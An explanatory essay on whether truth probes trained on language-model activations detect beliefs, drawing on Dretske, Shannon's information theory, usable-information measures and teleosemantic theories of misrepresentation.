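# Why Information Decoded from a Language Model Is Not Yet a Belief

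## What it means to decode a sentence's truth, and what belief requires

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its replies by picking a likely word, adding it to the passage and running the computation again. Each computation produces a very large number of intermediate values. Since about 2022, several research groups have shown that a small statistical classifier can often use these values to correctly classify the sentence the model is processing as true or false. Researchers call the classifier a probe, and they call this process decoding the sentence's truth.

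Some researchers go further and describe the result as reading what the model knows or believes. Whether that description is right depends as much on what belief is as on how computers work. A fuel gauge's needle varies with the petrol in the tank, but we don't conclude from this that the car believes its tank is full.

### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a code number. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers. At this stage the embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so "bat" has the same embedding in a text about baseball as in one about caves.

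The lists now pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. First, a mechanism called attention mixes into each token's list some of the numbers belonging to earlier tokens, so that "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball" came before it. Then a small neural network processes each list separately. This produces a new list for every token, and the numbers in these lists are that layer's activations. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from earlier layers to later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the list for the final token into a probability for each possible next token. If the input is "Toronto is in", a good model gives "Canada" a high probability and "banana" a tiny one.

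Even a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose internals anyone can inspect, computes about 131,000 activations for each token, with 4,096 at each of its 32 layers. These activations last only as long as the computation. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, stay the same until someone trains the model further. Developers first adjust the weights on a very large body of text so that the model predicts the next token better, then adjust them again towards replies that human or AI raters prefer.

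### How researchers train a probe

To build a probe, researchers need sentences they already know to be true or false. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", each labelled 1 if true and 0 if false. They fed each sentence to the model and recorded the activations at its last token, the full stop, in all 32 layers. They used the last token because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only its activations can reflect the whole sentence. They then trained a separate probe for each layer.

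The mathematics is simple. Write *h* for the list of activations that one sentence produces at one layer, and μ for the average of such lists over the training sentences. The probe consists of a list *w* of 4,096 numbers, one for each activation. It multiplies each entry of *h* − μ by the matching entry of *w*, adds up the products to get a score *z*, and squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

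p(true) = σ(*z*), where *z* = *w* · (*h* − μ) and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A score of 0 gives an output of 0.5, a score of 3 gives about 0.95, and a score of −3 gives about 0.05. Training adjusts *w* until the outputs agree with the labels as closely as possible. *w* is a direction in the space of possible activations, with the true sentences towards one end and the false ones towards the other. Researchers call it a truth direction.

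Such probes can work very well. On plain sentences about cities, Poulis and colleagues' probes separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Keller and Eisenmann describe a somewhat more elaborate classifier, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, that reached 94% accuracy on test statements using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Keller and Eisenmann compare the method to brain imaging, in which researchers use a classifier to infer from a scan what a person's brain is representing. Models are easier to study this way because every activation can be inspected exactly, whereas a scanner's smallest unit averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

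However, researchers supply the labels, and training the probe uses neither the answers the model would give about Paris nor anything the later layers do with the activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as relying on information rather than use. A probe shows that an internal state correlates with something in the world, but it does not show what the state does inside the system.

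### What "true" for "Toronto is in Canada" leaves open

Suppose someone trains a probe in this way and then gives the model the sentence "Toronto is in Canada". The probe returns 0.97, which counts as "true".

So far, this shows that the sentence's activations resemble those of the true training sentences more than those of the false ones. The model may have registered that Toronto is in Canada, or only that people often write sentences like this one and seldom write that Toronto is in Peru. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) rely on truth probes throughout *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, but they grant that the probes may track a statement's coherence, or its likelihood of appearing, rather than belief. The activations may also reflect the truth of the sentence without the rest of the model using that information. To choose between these possibilities, and to know whether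 even the most favourable one amounts to belief, we need some idea of what a belief is.

### Three marks of belief

Philosophers use "belief" for anything a person takes to be the case, including something as ordinary and certain as having a head. What a person believes is a proposition, which sentences in different languages can express equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) classes belief as a propositional attitude, one of several stances a mind can take towards a proposition. People keep their beliefs while asleep, and Chalmers suggests that a neural network's counterpart of these standing beliefs would lie in its weights, while its activations would hold only momentary judgements. So if a probe that reads a model's activations on "Toronto is in Canada" finds anything like belief, it finds a momentary judgement.

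Philosophers disagree about what belief ultimately is, but there is wide agreement on some of its marks.

*Beliefs can be false.* Someone who believes that Toronto is in the United States is mistaken, but someone who only wishes it were is not, because wishes do not have to match the facts. Suppose a model has learned from bad training data to believe that Toronto is in the United States. A probe that correctly reads the model's belief should return "false" for "Toronto is in Canada". If it keeps returning "true", it is tracking geography instead of the model's belief. In the strict sense of "information" that the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed, no state can carry the information that Toronto is in the United States, because that is false.

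*Beliefs and goals together guide action.* A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella, provided that they want to stay dry and think that umbrellas help. If a model believes that Toronto is in Canada and aims to help a traveller who asks which currency to bring, it should recommend Canadian dollars. If it aimed to mislead the traveller, it would use the same belief to recommend something else. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, conclude that internal representations do not suffice for beliefs and desires unless robust dispositions to act accompany them. This is hard to test in a system that can act only by producing text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the case of a model that asserts one thing and then contradicts it. An observer could look at what a person does, but when a model only produces text, it is unclear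 which of the two assertions should count as its belief.

*Beliefs fit with other beliefs.* Someone who believes that Toronto is in Canada, and that Canada is in North America, will normally conclude that Toronto is in North America and reject the sentence "Toronto is not in Canada". The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a belief has definite content only within a rich network of other beliefs. That may ask too much, and people's beliefs are never perfectly consistent, so the requirement is best treated as a matter of degree. Probes can fall well short of it. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city sentences and applied them to sentences containing "not", the probes at layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false sentences above true ones.

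### Representing without believing

Even a state that clearly represents that Toronto is in Canada might not be a belief. A person can suppose that Toronto is in Canada for the sake of argument, imagine it while reading a novel, or want it to be true. These attitudes all represent the same proposition. Chalmers concludes that, in AI research, knowing which proposition a system represents is of limited use without knowing the system's attitude toward it, because a system that represents a war as having happened is very different from one that has the war as its goal.

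Imagining is the hardest of these to tell from believing, because imagined propositions hang together too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) recounts an experiment in which children at a pretend tea party, with empty cups, saw one cup tipped over. They went on to treat that cup as empty and the others as full. Their pretence followed the ordinary rules of inference, so logical order among a system's representations does not show that it believes any of them. Action separates the two more reliably. A man who believes that his trousers are on fire reaches for water, and a man who imagines it typically stays in his chair. (Some philosophers think that imagination does drive action directly in pretend play, so the line is not perfectly clean.)

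This issue matters in practice because language models play roles readily and often. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play fifteen characters from past eras, using 300 in-character exchanges for each. The model took on the character's identity in about 98% of tests. They then used a probe to test falsehoods that the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where 0 marks the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the readings rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model maintained such claims just 14% of the time. The model seems to have been acting a part. The probe readings support that conclusion only if the probe tracks something like belief, which is in dispute, but the fact that the model usually backed down is separate evidence for it.

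### Three accounts of belief

The marks describe how beliefs behave but do not settle what beliefs are. Three accounts dominate the philosophical discussion, and they differ on whether a believer needs any particular internal state.

*Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) summarizes representationalism as the view that believing something means having an inner representation with that content, which plays the causal role in one's thinking that is typical of belief. Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known defender, took these representations to be sentences in an inner language, and philosophers speak of such a sentence as being in the "belief box". A probe might find a candidate for the representation, but researchers would still need to show that it plays this causal role. The representation also need not be a pattern of activations. According to *AI Wellbeing*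 (2025), language agents, which work with beliefs and goals written in ordinary sentences, meet Fodor's conditions with English as their inner language.

Dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel hold that believing something is just having a certain pattern of actual and potential reactions. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous, which is just being disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on. The believer's inner workings matter only insofar as they support the pattern. Because Schwitzgebel counts conscious feelings as part of the pattern, he suggests the term "belief*" for what a language model might have without them.

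Interpretationists, chiefly Davidson and Daniel Dennett, tie belief to how an observer can make sense of a system's behaviour. On Dennett's version, a system believes something if its behaviour is hard to predict from its physics or design but follows a simple pattern once an observer attributes that belief and suitable desires to it. For example, if a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, the belief that a hurricane may be coming makes sense of both actions. This view requires no specific internal state, and Dennett accepts that a good enough chess computer would have beliefs.

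Only representationalism, then, makes an internal state part of what belief is, but a model's internal states can still be evidence of belief on the other accounts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, concede that many theories can do without internal representations, and recommend looking for them anyway because of the evidence available. An economist can measure a person's confidence by offering bets for money. A language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it, but researchers can inspect all of its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose judging any representations found there by four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

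A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector for language models must detect what the model believes. A probe may detect only whether a statement is true. Such a probe would miss a lie if the model asserted something true that it believed was false, and it would label an honest mistake as a lie.

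## Why carrying information is not enough

When a probe separates true sentences from false ones, researchers often conclude that the model's activations carry information about truth. They are usually right, but footprints also carry information, and they have no beliefs. Philosophers and computer scientists have defined "carrying information" precisely in different ways, and none of these definitions makes it the same as believing.

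### Dretske's definition

The best-known philosophical definition comes from Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). As Dretske (1983) restates it in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when two conditions hold:

P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1.

Here *s* is an object, F is a property it may have, and *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if it is certain, given the position of the needle, that there is petrol in the tank. The second condition ensures that the signal adds to what the receiver already knew.

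The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in because it would not read 72°F if that room were at a different temperature. It carries no information about another room that happens to be at 72°F.

Requiring a probability of 1 is demanding, and Dretske gives three reasons for it. One is that a lower threshold would let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying their combination, which he finds unacceptable. If the threshold were 0.9, for example, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a sentence is about Canada and 0.91 probable that the sentence is true, but less than 0.9 probable that it is both.

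A threshold below 1 would also break what Dretske calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect photocopy of a perfect photocopy loses nothing. But suppose the threshold is 0.9, and each of two links holds with probability 0.91. If their errors are independent, the probability that both hold is about 0.83, so each link would carry the information but the two together would not.

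The third reason is that information is tied to knowledge. If you draw a ball at random, without looking, from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red. Dretske sees no reason to suppose that you still have the information that it is red. He also sees no way to set a probability threshold below 1 that isn't arbitrary.

Dretske argues that a gauge can carry information even though nothing in practice is certain and its spring might break. On his account, we measure information against a background of stable conditions, which he calls channel conditions, and do not count their possible failure. Similarly, we call a refrigerator empty even though it contains air and dust.

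Requiring a probability of 1 rules out false information, because if the probability of petrol given the reading is 1, there is petrol. For Dretske, false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. If believing something were just being in a state that carries the information that it is true, nobody could have a false belief.

### One signal, many contents

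Another difference between carrying information and believing is that pieces of information are, as Dretske describes them, nested in one another. Whatever carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is not a circle, and that it is a circle or a square. Similarly, if a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button.

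Beliefs are more selective than information. All water contains oxygen, so a signal that carries the information that a liquid is water also carries the information that the liquid contains oxygen. But a child can believe that the liquid is water without having any beliefs about oxygen.

A model's activations also carry many kinds of information at once. The list of numbers a model computes at the end of "Toronto is in Canada" may carry the information that the sentence mentions a city, that it has no "not" in it, that it is not about Peru and that it is in English. Researchers could train a successful probe for each of these. Which one they find depends on the labels they supply, so a truth probe's success does not show that the activations are about truth in particular.

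Dretske's best illustration is a glance around a well-lit room with 28 people in plain view. Your visual experience carries the information that there are 28 people, since you see each one. But you don't count them, so you could only guess the number and don't believe that it is 28.

Dretske explains the difference between carrying information and believing it by how the information is coded. A photograph of an apple carries the information that it is an apple along with its colour, its size and the orange beside it, which Dretske calls analog coding. The statement "That is an apple" carries the same piece of information and leaves the rest out, which is digital coding. On his view, recognizing or believing something requires converting information from analog to digital form, and so discarding some of it. A program that recognizes the letter A, for example, must respond in the same way to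 every A, whatever its size, slant or colour, rather than merely pass along everything it receives.

A truth probe does discard information. It reduces 4,096 activations to one score, and ideally gives the same answer for "Toronto is in Canada" and "Canada is the country where Toronto is". But researchers built the probe, and it is not part of the model. Similarly, someone could count the 28 people in a photograph of the room, but their count would not give you the belief that there were 28.

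### Measuring information in bits

Research on probes mostly uses a statistical notion of information, from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Let *Z* be the label of a sentence, 1 for true and 0 for false, and let *h* be its activations. The information that *h* holds about *Z* is the amount by which knowing *h* reduces uncertainty about *Z*:

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*).

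H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* before we look at the activations, and H(*Z* | *h*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the sentences are true, H(*Z*) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Nobody can compute H(*Z* | *h*) directly, because that would require the true probability of each label given each possible list of activations. A probe supplies an estimate *q* of those probabilities. For each test sentence, researchers take −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, then average the results. This average is the probe's cross-entropy, H_q(*Z* | *h*). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) set out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* why it can never be too low:

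H_q(*Z* | *h*) = H(*Z* | *h*) + (average error of *q*), and so I(*Z*; *h*) ≥ H(*Z*) − H_q(*Z* | *h*).

The error term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Because this term is never negative, a poor probe makes the activations look less informative than they are.

Suppose that half the sentences are true and that the probe is right 90% of the time, always giving 0.9 to the answer it favours. It is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate. Its cross-entropy is

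−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the activations hold at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about truth. A calibrated probe whose confidence varied from sentence to sentence, but which was still right 90% of the time, would give a bound at least as high. An overconfident one would not. If the probe gave 0.999 to its favoured answer every time and was still wrong on a tenth of the sentences, its cross-entropy would be about 0.998 bits, and the bound would fall almost to zero.

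This quantity suits experiments because it applies even when connections are imperfect. However, it is an average over all the sentences. Dretske points out that we can average the amount of information that messages carry, but not their content. For example, we cannot average the news that his grandmother has had a stroke with the news that his daughter is getting married. A figure of 0.53 bits is therefore not enough to determine what the activations for any one sentence represent.

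### Why decodability is cheap

Pimentel and colleagues draw a surprising conclusion from these definitions. A model computes its activations from a text, and a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, implies that computing something from a text cannot add information that the text lacked. If different texts always produce different activations, nothing disappears either, since one could in principle work back from the activations to the text. Write *S* for the text. Then

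I(*Z*; *h*) = I(*Z*; *S*).

The activations hold exactly as much information about any property of the text as the text does.

That different texts produce different activations was a plausible assumption in 2020. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for the kind of model behind today's chatbots, under mild conditions. If a network starts from random weights and goes through ordinary training, the probability that two given texts lead to the same activations at the last token is zero. They also compared the activations for about 5 billion pairs of texts in several models and found no matches. Their algorithm recovers a text from the activations at every position in one layer by trying candidate tokens until one fits. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 50 ten-token texts without error.

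Given how the world is, the wording of "Toronto is in Canada" determines whether it is true, so the text carries the full 1 bit of information about its label. The activations then carry 1 bit as well. The same is true for sentences whose truth nobody has ever checked, and even for an untrained network with random weights, because the proof covers that case too. Such a network has no beliefs about Toronto. The 0.53 bits in the example above were a lower bound on the information in the activations, which is 1 bit in theory, so the shortfall reflects the limits of the probe.

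Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a probe's finding a property in the activations is no different from its learning the task by itself. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello from its own training, and work out the board itself, even if the model did not represent the board.

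### The reply from ease of extraction

Most researchers who use probes are asking a narrower question, which is whether the model has put a property into a form that is easy to read. To find out, they train simple probes, and some compare them with controls in which the labels are arbitrary. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this is a different question, and end by recommending it. They compared an older language model, BERT, with a method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context. In theory, BERT's activations cannot hold less information about a word's part of speech than these fixed lists do, but in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was no higher. The probes were measuring what they could learn to extract from a limited set of examples.

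Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had already made the idea exact in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is a collection of encrypted messages from an opponent. In Shannon's sense the messages hold a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decipher them, but anyone without the key learns almost nothing. So Xu and colleagues fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes, and define H_V(*Z* | *h*) as the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can reach. The usable information is then

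I_V(*h* → *Z*) = H_V(*Z*) − H_V(*Z* | *h*).

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is restricted, the data-processing inequality can fail, so computation can create usable information, as deciphering a message does.

Suppose every city and every country in a list of sentences about cities appears equally often in true sentences and in false ones. A linear probe that sees only which words a sentence contains then gets no usable information about truth, because truth depends on the combination of city and country. If a linear probe trained on the model's activations does well, including on cities that were not in the probe's training set, the model's layers have matched cities to countries. That would be a real discovery about the model, and Pimentel's argument does not undermine it.

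How much such a result shows depends on the choice of V and the amount of data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revises the earlier analysis by measuring what a learner could extract from a given number of labelled examples. With very few examples, using BERT's activations made predictions worse than ignoring the word altogether, because the learner fitted chance patterns in the data. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes measuring what the activations add to a baseline by comparing a probe trained on both with one trained on the baseline and zeros in place of the activations.

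Simple probes are attractive because they are supposed to approximate how the model's later layers read the activations. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that it is uncertain how well linear probes approximate what neurons do in biological brains. Single neurons can do more than linear decoding, which makes linear probes too strict, but each neuron has few connections, which may make the probes too generous. Later layers of a language model also do non-linear computation, so a model could in principle use a property that no linear probe finds.

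Even a perfect match would not show that the model uses the information, which is the gap Chalmers points to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that models encode linguistic properties they do not need for the task they were trained on. Ease of extraction makes it more plausible that the model uses the information, but does not prove it. Measuring ease of extraction also does not solve the problem of error. If a model had learned that Toronto is in the United States, and its activations reflected this, a probe trained on the true labels would have higher cross-entropy, so the usable information would fall. That fall would indicate a weaker connection between the activations and the facts, but not that the model had a fact wrong.

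### Signals that only raise the probability

The natural way to make room for error is to relax Dretske's definition. In *Probability and information*, a reply to Dretske, Suppes objects that real instruments never meet Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1. Every Geiger counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when no particle is there, yet Suppes thinks it would be absurd to say that an experiment using one conveys no information. He also objects to the xerox principle, because copying introduces errors and we expect information to decay as it passes from one person to the next.

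Several philosophers have therefore proposed that a signal carries information about a fact if it makes the fact more probable. *Information Without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini, 2010) gives the example of a doorbell. Children sometimes ring it and run away, so a ring makes a visitor much more likely but not certain. On this definition, a probe's reading of 0.9 carries information if it raises the probability that the sentence is true. If 90% of the sentences on a list are true, a probe that calls every sentence true is right 90% of the time, but it carries no information because its output doesn't change the probability that any given sentence is true.

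On probabilistic theories of information, a signal can be unreliable, but this does not mean that it can be false, or that the doorbell misinforms you when the children ring it. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* examines how three such theories treat a signal that occurs without the fact it usually accompanies.

Scarantino and Piccinini hold that the ring carries only the information that there is probably a visitor, which is still true when the children have run away. Ruth Millikan holds that a ring without its usual cause carries no information about visitors, so it conveys nothing false about them. Stegmann notes that her view also gives up the idea that an imperfect correlation is enough to carry information, because the children's ring belongs to the same imperfectly correlated type as every other ring. Only Nicholas Shea's account allows the ring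 to carry the information that there is a visitor when there is none. Critics object that this abandons the usual distinction between information and representation, in which only representations can be wrong.

Even if we allowed states to carry false information, we would still need a way to tell which states are false. Suppose that the activations for "Toronto is in the United States" resemble those of true sentences, and that the probe returns 0.9. Activations of this type make it more probable that the sentence is true, but they may also make it more probable that the sentence is common in the training text, or that it names a city and a country on the same continent. The sentence is false, but Toronto and the United States are on the same continent. Since the activations raise the probability of both properties, raising probability gives no reason to say that the state misrepresents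 the sentence as true rather than correctly represents the two places as being on the same continent.

Measuring the connection signal by signal doesn't help. Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* proposes a measure for individual signals. It divides the probability of a state of affairs given the signal by its probability without the signal, then takes the logarithm. With balanced labels, a reading of 0.9 gives "true" a value of log₂(0.9/0.5), about 0.85 bits, and "false" a value of log₂(0.1/0.5), about −2.3 bits. Weighting these by how often each occurs gives the 0.53 bits of the earlier example. But the reading supports "true" by 0.85 bits whether the sentence is true or not. The measure gives the strength of the evidence, and a reading can be good evidence for something false without being mistaken.

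Scarantino and Piccinini recognize a kind of information that can be false, which they call nonnatural information. Three rings on a bus's bell mean, by convention, that the bus is full, so if a distracted driver rings three times on an almost empty bus, the rings give false information. But they treat carrying nonnatural information as the same thing as representing, and they grant that it needs explaining just as much, so it cannot explain how activations come to represent anything. For this reason Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that activations carry information about a property, that the model use this information, and that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. Dretske never equated belief with carrying information either. On his account, a false belief is a state that fails to carry the information it developed,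 through learning, to carry.

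## How a state can be false: theories of misrepresentation

Suppose a pattern of activity in someone's brain usually occurs when they see a horse. One dark night, the same pattern occurs when they see a cow. We would naturally say they mistook the cow for a horse. But if the pattern means "horse, or cow on a dark night", it has been right every time. What makes it mean "horse" instead? Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement joined by "or".

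The same question arises when a language model processes "Toronto is in the United States". Its activations might misrepresent the sentence as true, or they might correctly represent Toronto and the United States as being on the same continent. A theory of misrepresentation should give us a reason to prefer one of these descriptions.

### Why correlation does not settle the matter

Misrepresentation is hardest to explain on what Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, which holds that a symbol means whatever reliably causes it. As Cummins explains in *Covariance II*, someone who holds this theory can never find an error, because discovering that a cow caused the horse symbol is a reason to add cows to its meaning. Even if cows rarely cause the symbol, we can describe the circumstances in enough detail (this cow, from this angle, with no moon) that they reliably produce it. Some mistakes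 are also regular, like those of a person who takes every shrew for a mouse.

Defining content by probabilities instead of causes makes the problem worse. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, notes that a bird is more likely to be an eagle or a crow than to be an eagle. If a state meant whatever it made most probable, its content would tend to be a long disjunction. If that disjunction included everything that ever triggers the state, the state would never be false.

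We use error to explain failure, so if we accepted the disjunctions and did without error, we would lose those explanations. In Shea's examples, a man misses his train because he thinks it is not yet eight o'clock, and a rat fails to reach its food because cells in its hippocampus misrepresent where it is. Similarly, someone might walk up to the cow with a saddle because they take it for a horse, and the content "horse or cow on a dark night" would not explain why they brought the saddle.

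Another repair is to define the symbol's meaning as whatever would cause it in ideal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal. If they are the ones in which people make no mistakes, the theory presupposes the notion of error it is meant to explain. Cummins doubts that any purely physical description can specify them, because whether a cow triggers the right symbol also depends on the person's attention, knowledge and inferences.

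### Dretske's learning period

Under Dretske's strict definition, information cannot be false, so in 1981 he tried to explain error by distinguishing learning a concept from using it later. While someone learns to recognize horses, he supposed, conditions are good enough that only horses trigger a particular mental symbol. The symbol then carries the information that a horse is present, and the learner comes to rely on it. The symbol keeps this meaning after the learning period, so if a cow later triggers it, it falsely represents the cow as a horse.

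Fodor objected that the end of the learning period is arbitrary. People don't stop learning about horses on a particular day, and if we put the end of learning after the first cow instead of before it, the symbol's meaning changes. Also, if a cow had wandered past on a dark night during the learning period, it would have triggered the symbol then too. So by Dretske's own standard, which requires a lawful connection, the symbol never carried the information that a horse was present, even if the learner happened to see only horses.

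Cummins adds that creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever doing so perfectly. Dretske could stipulate that a creature has learned only when its performance is perfect, but then there may be no learning at all. Dretske's account also leaves out any innate representations.

### Functional meaning and the magnetic bacteria

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske turned to functions. A function is what a thing is for, and a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. Let *d* be a device, such as a fuel gauge, and *w* the thing it monitors, such as the tank. On Dretske's definition, as Cummins interprets it, *d*'s being in state G means that *w* is F when:

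- *d* has the function of varying with the condition of *w*, and
- *d* does this partly by being in G exactly when *w* is F.

Dretske called this functional meaning. If someone fills the tank with water, the needle still points to "full". It does not indicate fuel, but its function is still to do so, so it misrepresents the tank as full of fuel.

A gauge gets its function from the people who built it. Most philosophers in this tradition explain the functions of states inside animals by their history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), they usually hold that a thing's function is whatever natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, selected things of that type for doing.

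Dretske's test case was a group of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards magnetic north, so bacteria that swim in that direction move away from the surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to them. Southern bacteria have their magnets reversed, so they also swim down. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the North Atlantic, it swims up into the toxic surface water and dies.

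Whether the bacterium's magnets misrepresent anything depends on how we describe their function. If their function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, they misrepresent it in an ocean where following the magnetic field leads the bacterium toward oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the field, they are working correctly there, and even a bar magnet held nearby would not make them misrepresent anything. The bacteria's evolutionary history does not decide between the descriptions, because the magnets helped them avoid oxygen *by* indicating the field. Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of error. He also saw that a similarly modest description of function might explain away every other apparent mistake.

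Dretske's remedy was to require a more complicated creature. Suppose that a bacterium also has a temperature sensor, which helps because surface water is generally warmer, and that an internal state R makes it change direction in response to either sensor. R cannot mean that the magnetic field has changed direction, because temperature sometimes triggers it. It could still mean "a magnetic change or a temperature change", which is the disjunction problem again. Dretske therefore added that the creature must be able to learn new signs of oxygen-free water throughout its life. Then no fixed list of signs matches R, but the signs all have oxygen-free water in common.

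The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Dretske's appeal to learning seems to rule out misrepresentation by innate senses. Cummins objects that Dretske's argument no longer relies on functions. Dretske excludes the magnetic field because R would not correlate with it even in optimal conditions, which is a point about correlation alone. This does not help with a symbol that both mice and shrews trigger, because we still need to know whether the symbol's function is to vary with mice only. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that the appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible.

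### Indicators that learning puts to work

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) ties content to action. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, illustrates the account with a rat that gets food by pressing a bar, but only when a light is on. The rat already has a perceptual state C that indicates that the light is on, but at first C is not connected to bar-pressing. Training connects them because C indicates that the light is on. C thereby acquires the function of indicating this, and so represents it. Since C now also helps control the rat's behaviour, Stich describes it as a belief on Dretske's account, or at least a proto-belief. C is closer to a belief than a gauge's reading is, because C's connection with the world explains why the rat acts on it.

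Stich doubts that Dretske's account settles what C represents. C also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch, that pressing the bar will deliver a piece of Rat Chow, and that pressing the bar will deliver food. Dretske gives no analysis of function that would determine which of these C represents, and Stich's own intuitions don't settle it either. The same problem arises outside the laboratory. A dog that hides when its owner fumbles drunkenly with the lock may have a state about the sound, the drunkenness or the coming beating.

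Stich also argues that it can be unclear what a state indicates. Monarch butterflies taste foul to birds, and viceroys are harmless butterflies that look like them. A bird that learns to avoid monarchs where there are no viceroys has a state that indicates monarchs. Where viceroys are common, the same state indicates only "monarch or viceroy". If viceroys become steadily rarer from one end of a region to the other, there is no principled point at which the state begins to indicate monarchs alone, so when a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, we cannot say whether it has made a mistake. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) also concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thought the failure pointed towards a better theory.

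### Looking at what uses the state

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau ask what must be true for the response to a state to succeed, rather than what causes the state. Their theories are teleosemantic, which means they explain content by functions. Both emphasize the functions of whatever uses the state, which Millikan calls the state's consumer.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of vervet monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys look up when they hear one call, which protects them from eagles, and run into trees when they hear another, which protects them from leopards. In general, suppose a consumer of a state R, such as a monkey hearing a call, responds with behaviour B and has the function of achieving an end E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures B brings about E. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle overhead, so that call means "eagle". The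 producer and consumer of a state can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements.

This theory handles the disjunction problem. The call would still mean "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes triggered it far more often than eagles did, because looking up at a cloud brings no benefit. Frequent failure does not change the call's function, just as sperm have the function of fertilizing eggs although nearly all die without doing so. On the same theory, the bacteria's magnets would be about oxygen-free water, because swimming along the field benefits the bacteria only when it takes them away from oxygen.

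False beliefs can be useful, which seems to break the link between truth and success. Papineau considers a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream that has dried up and happens to find a pool on the way. He replies that the monkey's thirst has led to water, but its belief has not done its job of guiding the monkey to water in the stream. A harder case is the suggestion that most people overrate their social standing and are more enterprising as a result. If so, Papineau says, the belief has two functions. It encourages enterprise, which does not determine its content, and it guides action towards whatever the person currently wants, which requires the belief to be true. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win money needs to actually be popular.

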